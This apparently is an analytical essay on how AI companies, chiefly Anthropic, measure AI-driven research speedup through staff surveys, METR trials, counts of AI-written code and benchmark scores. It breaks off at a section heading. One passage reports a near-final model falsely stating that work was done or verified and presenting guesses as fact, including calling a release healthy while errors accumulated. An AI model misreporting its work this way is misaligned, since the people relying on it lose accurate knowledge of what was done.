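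The S-1 is harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC found this an unusual amount of attention to risk, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The two readings are compatible, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a very long list can make existential risk seem as ordinary as competition or staff turnover.

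The incentives also change over time. While Anthropic was below its threshold, a higher estimate brought it closer to new duties. Now that it has declared the threshold met, it has less reason to keep its speedup estimates below two, although regulators and rivals are still watching. If the threshold was holding its estimates down, the speedup in its next risk report should be noticeably larger than in the August one, and should have grown by more than the true pace did. Only someone with access to the private data for both periods could check this.

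## Staff surveys of productivity

Anthropic got its fourfold figure for Mythos Preview by surveying its staff. Much of the distrust of such surveys comes from an early 2025 experiment in which programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The AI tools they used are long out of date, but METR knows of no other study that has compared people's beliefs about their speedup with a measurement of the same people's work.

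### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the programmers had five years' experience with their project.

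Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then in effect flipped a coin for each of the 246 tasks to decide whether generative AI was allowed. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tools, or none. When programmers used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

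The programmers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and finished code changes. But AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by splitting one change into three.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing the study they still thought AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39% and those in machine learning 38%, although both groups had detailed information about the study's design.

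The slowdown itself is very weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The programmers knew their code extremely well, their projects had high standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work. It still matters that the programmers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the tasks.

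Correcting Anthropic's figure for that error gives different results depending on whether the error is treated as a difference or a ratio. Someone who reports a fourfold speedup is estimating that AI cuts the time their tasks take by 75%. If that estimate is 39 percentage points too high, the true cut is 36%, which is a speedup of about 1.6. But the programmers thought that tasks took 80% as long with AI when they really took 119% as long, so they underestimated the time by about a third. Correcting for that ratio reduces the fourfold speedup to about 2.7.

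The first answer is very close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, probably by coincidence. Both corrections take an error that 16 programmers made with early-2025 tools and apply it to people who use much better tools every day. They are mainly useful for showing how much a fourfold estimate could shrink if Anthropic's staff judge their own speed no better than those programmers did.

### When programmers won't work without AI

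In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February, from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data alone don't show that AI helped. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, and that its new estimates were too low. Recruitment had become harder because more programmers refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would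 take 20 by hand: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. All ten then take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a drop from 80 hours to 72 and report a saving of 10%. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the tasks measured and those left out. The trial also understates the saving if the programmers who rely on AI most don't take part.

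Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it is. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

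METR infers the bias from what programmers expected of AI, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. The tasks programmers held back may not have suited AI as well as they thought. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, partly answers this objection. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save them at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. Programmers therefore seem to have had some sense of which tasks AI would speed up more, although the difference was modest.

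TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data. If half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall speedup would rise from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately used assumptions that favour a large speedup and did not present 20% as a best guess. But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because nobody measured the 20-hour tasks that people refused to submit, and AI may have helped with those far more than with anything in the sample.

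As AI improves, more people will presumably refuse to work without it, so trials that require some participants to do so will become less reliable. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoids part of this problem because nobody had to go without AI. Companies still rely mostly on staff surveys to learn how much AI helps with a researcher's whole job.

### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

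METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median reported uplifts were 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers and 71 researchers.

Extra work of little value, like the imagined team's dashboards, can open a gap of this size. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the website takes 10% of the working week and would have taken 30 times as long without AI, while AI does nothing for the other 90% of the week. Doing the same week's work by hand would take

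0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

weeks. The academic can truthfully report a speed uplift of 3.9, almost exactly the figure Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, even though nine tenths of the work has not got any faster. How much more valuable the week was depends on the website, and most academics' websites aren't worth much. METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it cheap a "Cadillac task".

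A gap appears even if every task is worth doing. A METR (2026) note on how people switch between tasks gives another example, of an imaginary programmer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours by hand but one hour with AI, so the programmer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each.

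| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, so a fifth code change is worth less than the first. Under fairly general assumptions, the value uplift lies between the two speed figures. People who choose their tasks sensibly will gain more than AI saves them on their old work, but less than they would estimate from their current work. One of the assumptions is that people accurately judge how much AI helps with each task, which the 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt.

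METR had expected its survey to show an even larger gap between speed and value. Either respondents don't do many Cadillac tasks, or some of them reported speed when asked about value, in which case even the value figures are too high.

METR also examined the seven people who gave an answer of 10 or more to at least two of its three value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described AI agents in ways that didn't match METR's own sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two gave too little information to judge. METR therefore didn't confirm any of the seven people's answers. But this was an informal check of the most extreme answers, and it doesn't show that the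 typical answer of 1.4 to 2 is wrong. METR considered averages that high plausible.

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. They know the 2025 trial better than anyone, and METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

The sample is another reason for caution. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and contacts. People with strong views about AI are probably more likely to finish a long survey about it. Companies can get much better response rates from their own employees, but those employees often own shares in the company and helped to build the tool they are judging.

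Companies could also use records of what people did with AI instead of relying on memory. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January to estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR's analyst regarded these figures as a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gains were substantially lower. Transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give to AI, so the website problem is worse here.

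### Anthropic's figures

In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a survey of 16 technical staff, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

With only 16 answers, a single one can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. The median is less sensitive, but it still depends on the middle two answers.

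Anthropic probably lowered the result by deliberately including people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. The company explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who hardly use a model can't judge it well. It also said that the new estimates were lower than the earlier ones. The decision to survey a broader group suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to get an impressive figure.

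Amodei was more cautious than his staff. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. If he meant the speed of Anthropic's overall progress, this is equivalent under Greenblatt's formula to a serial labour acceleration of roughly 1.5, compared with the staff's median of 2. Whatever he meant, investors who listened to the interview would have heard a smaller number than those who read the survey would have seen.

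The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview followed in April. METR describes its source as a Slack poll of 130 people, a far larger sample than 16. Anthropic reported a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large answers than an ordinary mean does. For answers of 2 and 8, for example, the ordinary mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 4. This was a fairly conservative choice, and METR thinks it can be justified if people's errors tend to be multiplicative, so that someone is as likely to double the true figure as to halve it.

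The two surveys are not reliable evidence that Mythos Preview made staff 60% more productive than Opus 4.6 had (4 divided by 2.5). The 2.5 is an ordinary mean, but the 4 is a geometric mean. The ordinary mean for Mythos Preview must have been higher than 4, since the answers varied widely. The surveys also had different respondents, and people who answer a Slack poll about a new model may be the ones who are excited about it.

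A bigger problem is that the system card omits the wording of the question and the time people spent on their answers. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, also complained about the second omission. If staff were thinking of speed, and the ratio of value to speed in METR's survey also holds at Anthropic, the fourfold figure corresponds to a value uplift of between 1.9 and 2.7, before any correction for people misjudging their speed. Kwa's code-based estimate was also above 2, though others at METR disagree with it. A figure of around 2 seems a reasonable guess for April, but Greenblatt's 1.55 can't be ruled out.

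Staff may also count work as finished when it isn't. For its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. It found 16 cases in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not, and 41 in which it stated a guess as fact. In one of the 41, the model reported to an employee that a new software release looked healthy after checking for only one type of error, while tens of thousands of another type piled up. Someone who answered a survey before discovering a mistake like this would count the time saved but not the time needed to fix it. Such cases were fairly rare, together about 6% of the sample, but fixing one can take much longer than the original task.

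### A missing answer counted as a no

Anthropic also used the survey for Opus 4.6 to assess whether the model had reached a level of capability that called for stronger precautions. It asked the 16 participants whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on their answers.

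At first, 11 people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

This was inaccurate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would say that 15 people considered it unlikely and one had not answered directly.

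METR had deeper objections to the survey's design. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance offers little reassurance when the question is whether the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

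The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. At the start, staff read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for "ruling out or in" the higher safety level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which suggests to participants what the answer should be.

Anthropic had a sensible reason for contacting the five, since several of them had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But people can misread a question in either direction, and rechecking only the answers that imply high risk will correct only the mistakes that make the model look too capable. METR considered this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

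All of these flaws made the model look less capable. In the same survey, any confusion between speed and value would have made its effect on productivity look larger. One would expect roughly this pattern if companies want large figures for productivity and small ones for danger. One would also expect it from a hurried survey by people who weren't thinking about bias, and METR found no sign of anything worse. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but didn't, and METR expected the company to correct its report.

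Anthropic changed its approach for Mythos Preview. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but published them without doing so. Its next system card gave results from a longer survey about Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that staff were almost evenly split on whether the model could handle week-long tasks with ambiguous instructions, and that most did not expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher.

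### How to ask better questions

METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, to define value precisely, and to survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. METR thinks these people might give more realistic answers than those doing the work, because they have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile. But a manager who has just approved a very large AI budget may not be a neutral judge of it.

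METR wants questions about risk to be worded neutrally and to either let participants enter any percentage or include an option such as "<1% chance". It also asks companies to describe what access participants had to the model and for how long, since people can't easily judge the limits of a model they have used for only a few days.

Greenblatt cares less about surveying a representative sample than about finding employees who understand the various definitions of uplift and have thought hard about AI forecasting. He would also like an outside organisation to run the same survey at several companies. His approach should reduce confusion about the question, but people who spend their time forecasting AI progress may expect more progress than their colleagues do. Surveying both groups and publishing their answers separately would take little extra effort. If the informed employees answered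 1.5 and everyone else answered 4, the gap would suggest that the higher figure partly reflected confusion about the question.

Companies could also survey the same people again later. METR's respondents recalled a value uplift of about 1.3 in March 2025, estimated it at 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR hopes to survey them again. If they then report an uplift of 4, either AI will have improved faster than they expected or their sense of what counts as a large uplift will have changed. Comparing their work from both periods might help show which.

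Since April, Anthropic has relied less on published surveys. In the Mythos 5 card, it used the trend in benchmark scores, automated tests and unpublished internal measures of acceleration to judge that AI had not doubled its pace. The roughly twelvefold uplift that Cotra reported in November came from informal staff estimates, so outsiders know even less about how Anthropic's staff arrived at it than about the fourfold figure. Readers can't tell how much of the increase from fourfold to twelvefold reflects better models and how much reflects more websites.

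OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a staff survey with a comparable uplift figure. OpenAI came closest in September, when it cited its staff's impression of a speedup, but it didn't say how many people it had asked or how large they thought the speedup was. METR has offered to help AI companies run its survey, which would let outsiders compare answers to the same question across companies for the first time.

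## Counts of AI-written code

A company can count the code its AI writes without asking staff how productive they feel. The best-known counts come from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person as they had before coding agents arrived.

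### What Anthropic counted

The 80% is the share of lines of merged production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

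Anthropic calculated the eightfold figure by dividing the code merged by the number of contributors. Kwa notes that a contributor is anyone who has written code for the company in the past twelve months. The result is an average, which a few people can raise a lot, but the essay applies it to "the typical engineer". Suppose ten engineers each used to merge the same amount of code. If nine now merge three times as much and the tenth merges 53 times as much, the average increase is eightfold. AI use at OpenAI is very uneven, so the increase at Anthropic may be similarly uneven.

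The essay's introduction compares the present with "2021-2025", while its main text compares it with 2024. The correct baseline is 2021 to 2024, which Kwa uses. It is equivalent to 2024 alone because output per person stayed flat through those four years. The introduction's baseline is wrong if it includes 2025, because output rose that year and reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter. If output averaged 1.75 times the old level across 2025, the five-year average would be 1.15 times that level, and engineers in mid-2026 would be merging only about seven times that average.

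Press accounts repeated both versions. Fortune (2026) used "2021-2025" in an interview with Boris Cherny of Anthropic, The Next Web used 2024, and Nolan wrote "before 2025", which is also correct. Leaving out a caveat mattered much more. Anthropic had written that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Nolan and The Next Web both omitted this, and The Next Web introduced the figures with "The productivity gains are stark." The Decoder (2026) kept the caveat, but its headline used the leaders' 90% instead of the measured 80%.

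Anthropic cautioned in the essay that eight times as much code does not mean eight times the productivity. But it put the number in the introduction and the caveat much further down, and could have guessed that journalists would repeat the number without the caveat.

The essay also gives a larger multiple that is even easier to misread. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These multiples measure the program's speed rather than how quickly Anthropic's staff work, and the company warns that they don't represent a real-world training speedup.

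### What other companies count

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the 75% figure in April 2026, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited it in October. EconoTimes also reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. That definition is looser than Google's, so the gap between Google and the rest of the industry may be wider than the difference between the two figures.

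OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) points out that this could mean AI produced 80% of the lines, or only that it was involved in some way in 80% of the coding. Altman made a weaker claim in 2025, quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman* (2025), that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users." A Codex user can still write code by hand, so this describes how many people had adopted the tool. OpenAI has also reported that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the tokens its staff generate with AI each week, a total that excludes anything people type themselves.

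Anthropic's share has also changed with the definition. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, news articles reported him saying that this was now true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* agreed that the articles had summarised him fairly but concluded that the claim was false. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* put the share at 70% to 90%, counting code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code that people mostly wrote themselves. The stricter count in May was still only "more than 80%". If Redwood Research was right, Amodei overstated the share at the time, but it rose enough to make his claim roughly true within a year.

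Meta reportedly set a target for 2026 of having 65% of its engineers use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit. xAI does not appear to have published a comparable share. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, recently made a broader claim. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress and its faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But a company can also launch more often by releasing smaller improvements.

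Outsiders can check a little of this because OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex tool. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates by day for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% (only two of 101 days) a year earlier. On three quarters of the days, the estimate was under 12 hours.

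That looks modest next to Anthropic's eightfold increase, but the contributors may also have worked on private code that Epoch AI couldn't see. The estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Like any estimate of current-work acceleration, they are only an upper bound on the time saved, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### Why a share of code is not a speedup

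The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster a team works. For example, a team that writes 1,000 lines a week might start using an agent to write 800 of them. If checking those 800 lines takes as long as writing them used to, AI writes 80% of the code but the team is no faster. Another team might also get 80% of its code from an agent but merge 8,000 lines a week, all of them useful.

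AI's share of code is also least informative when AI writes most of the code. If people keep writing 200 lines a week and the agent goes from 1,800 lines to 19,800, total output rises tenfold while AI's share only rises from 90% to 99%. Anthropic's output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so its share could not have shown much of the change.

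If output per person is 8 times the old level and Claude accounts for 80% of it, as Anthropic reports, the other 20% is 1.6 times the old level. Engineers would then be producing 60% more code without Claude than they produced in total before AI. This is odd, particularly as one employee quoted in the essay hadn't written any code for about five months. The likely explanation, which Anthropic gives, is that much of the remaining 20% is unrecognised Claude code or the output of other software. This supports Anthropic's view that the 80% figure is conservative, but automatically generated lines also count towards the eightfold figure, which makes the eightfold figure less conservative.

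More code also has to go through review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem by comparing 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Few of these firms can resemble Anthropic, which has an automated reviewer and probably the heaviest AI users in the world, but Anthropic's engineers still have to decide which code to trust.

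### Kwa's model

The volume of code is more informative than the share written by AI. In a July note, Kwa uses the eightfold increase to try to estimate how much more research an average researcher gets done. Kwa calls this researcher uplift, which is the same quantity as serial labour acceleration.

Kwa first assumes that new code is as useful and concise as old code, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. The model then has four quantities:

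- *M* is code output per person as a multiple of the old level, here 8.
- *a* is how many times as much code a person produces per hour of coding.
- *U* is researcher uplift.
- σ (sigma) is how easily code can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments or interpreting results. If σ is low, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is little use without more of the other. If it is high, they are like butter and margarine.

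If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, two equations connect these quantities:

M = a^σ × U^(1−σ)

U = [½ × a^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the first equation reduces to M = a, and the second approaches U = √a. Coding is then eight times as fast, and uplift is √8, or 2.83. For other values of σ, one has to solve the two equations together. The results for a 40-hour week, 20 hours of which used to go on coding, are:

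| σ | Speedup per coding hour (*a*) | Hours now spent coding | Hours now spent on other work | Uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

Uplift barely changes, because a change in σ has two effects that nearly cancel. In the first row, extra code isn't worth much by itself, so researchers cut their coding to seven hours and put the 13 hours they save into other work. They can merge eight times as much code in that time only if AI has made coding extremely fast. In the last row, extra code is very valuable, so researchers spend most of the week on it and have less time for other work. The eightfold increase comes partly from these longer hours, so AI has made each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive.

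This makes a count of code more useful than a measurement of coding speed. If Anthropic had reported that coding was eight times as fast, uplift in the same model would range from 2.2 (σ = 0.5) to 4.5 (σ = 2).

However, the near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence that happens when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's engineers were merging 50 times as much code as before, uplift would be 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 7.1 with σ at 1. The model will therefore become less useful if the count keeps climbing.

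Kwa also uses the count to rule out very low values of σ. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers could at most double it by spending their coding time on it, so more than doubling the code would be pointless. An eightfold increase suggests that the extra code is useful, but it could also mean that people are merging a lot of code they don't need.

The assumption about how people spent their time before AI matters far more than σ. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, but admits being very unsure of it. With σ at 1, uplift is 8 raised to the power of the share of time spent coding, so a share of 70% gives 4.3 and a share of one third gives 2. To get an uplift above 2 from this model, anyone outside Anthropic has to assume that its researchers used to spend more than a third of their time writing code.

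Kwa also calculated uplift on the assumption that AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run. If AI makes low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, uplift is about 2.5. Uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixtures of code that Kwa finds plausible.

### How much of the code is padding?

AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers with usable data wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57 and the trial used much older models. If Anthropic's new code is longer by the same factor, its engineers are producing 4.4 times as much as before (8 ÷ 1.83), and uplift falls to about 2.1. In the version with high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

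Anthropic also reported in January that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per day as more of them used Claude Code. Lines of code per person had risen 2.5-fold by the end of 2025. If both figures have the same baseline, which Anthropic doesn't specify, the average pull request had become about 1.5 times as long. The code could have become wordier, or engineers could have been making bigger changes.

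Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the later growth. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them. Even if the entire increase up to the end of 2025 was padding, the remaining growth would be a factor of 3.2, for an uplift of 1.8. Kwa acknowledges, however, that engineers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated even if the models don't change.

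Concise code can also be nearly worthless for research. The essay describes how Claude made over 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they don't make the next model arrive sooner. If half of the new code were worth a tenth as much to research as the old code, the effective increase would be 4.4-fold and uplift would again be 2.1. Kwa's model already accounts for extra code being less valuable, so part of this discount would be counted twice.

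Kwa treats the hours that researchers devote to code as evidence of its value, but people may spend too much time directing agents because it can be fun. Suppose that, with σ at 1, researchers code for 30 hours a week when 20 would be best. They still merge eight times as much code, but they do half as much of everything else, so uplift is √(8 × ½), or 2, instead of 2.83. An outsider who saw only the code count couldn't tell which uplift was correct.

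Code counts become less reliable once people try to raise them. An engineer who wants a higher count can let an agent write redundant tests or keep code that should be deleted. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which makes the June figure somewhat more credible. But it also sells customers a dashboard that tracks pull requests and lines committed with Claude Code's help, and calls pull requests a "close proxy" for what engineering teams care about. The Next Web cites the engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that companies typically produce internal AI productivity numbers to hit adoption targets and that nobody can independently audit those numbers. Meta's target creates this kind of incentive. Anthropic's next count will deserve more suspicion than its first, because everyone at the company now knows that the number is well known.

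### Is uplift above two?

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' productivity at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about a 2.5-fold increase. By Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold increase would make research go about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa thinks productivity could have less than doubled only if at least one of the problems with the count were very large.

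Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, finds an uplift of two plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number, because this early in recursive self-improvement "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush also gives the problems more weight than Kwa does and worries more about who counts as a contributor. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's equations then give an uplift of about 1.6.

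Rush seems right that it wouldn't take a very large effect to bring uplift below two. In the basic model uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so it drops below two as soon as the true increase is less than fourfold. Two or three ordinary problems could easily combine to shrink the increase by the required factor of a little over two. An uneven distribution of code also lowers average uplift. In the example of ten engineers, nine would have an uplift of 1.7 and one would have an uplift of 7.3, for an average of 2.3, even if every line were useful.

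But the basic model also leaves out some reasons to expect more uplift, such as any help AI gives with the other half of the job. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa takes Anthropic's staff survey as a sign of such help, because help with coding alone would not easily explain the survey's fourfold answer.

The essay has more direct evidence. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models with these results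 can probably catch some research mistakes, but researchers would do worse if they always followed the models' suggestions. A modest gain like 1.3 seems about right, though the test can't establish a number.

The count was also rising quickly. Anthropic published its figure before the second quarter had ended, and Kwa extrapolates that output would exceed ten times the old level by the end of June. Assuming Rush's discounts and a gain of 1.3 on other work, a tenfold increase in output gives an uplift of about 2.1, and the published eightfold increase gives about 1.9. An uplift of roughly two by the middle of 2026 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the same count is consistent with anything from about 1.6 to a little over 3.

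Anthropic could narrow this range without revealing how it trains its models. It could publish how much time its researchers spent coding before and after they began using agents, which would help outsiders estimate σ and the starting share. It could measure wordiness by having an AI strip unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing how much remains. It could also count research code separately from product code, because a combined total is of little use to an investor or regulator who wants to know how soon the next model will arrive.

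## Benchmark scores and trend lines

Benchmark scores come closer to measuring the output of AI research than code counts, which measure an input. If a company's models gain more on a fixed scale each year than they used to, its progress has accelerated, regardless of how productive its staff feel. A steepening trend line is therefore more persuasive than a survey. But a company can report every score accurately and still exaggerate its pace through its choice of tests, models and the date at which the line bends.

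### Do developers report their scores accurately?

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, they mostly do. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with the result of its own runs:

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
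| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

(Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed.)

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. However, the test could only have caught fairly large exaggerations, because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points and a score had to be about 4 to 6 points off to count as significant. Six of the seven developers that published their own scores reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least six of seven would be high only about 6% of the time, so developers'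 scores may tend to be slightly high. But the average gap for those seven was only about one point, which is too small to matter to an investor.

A developer has little to gain from inventing a score that anyone can check by running a public benchmark on a released model. Outsiders can't check scores from internal tests or unreleased models. Epoch AI's comparison covers neither, and the newest models it includes date from 2025.

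### How an accurate score can flatter

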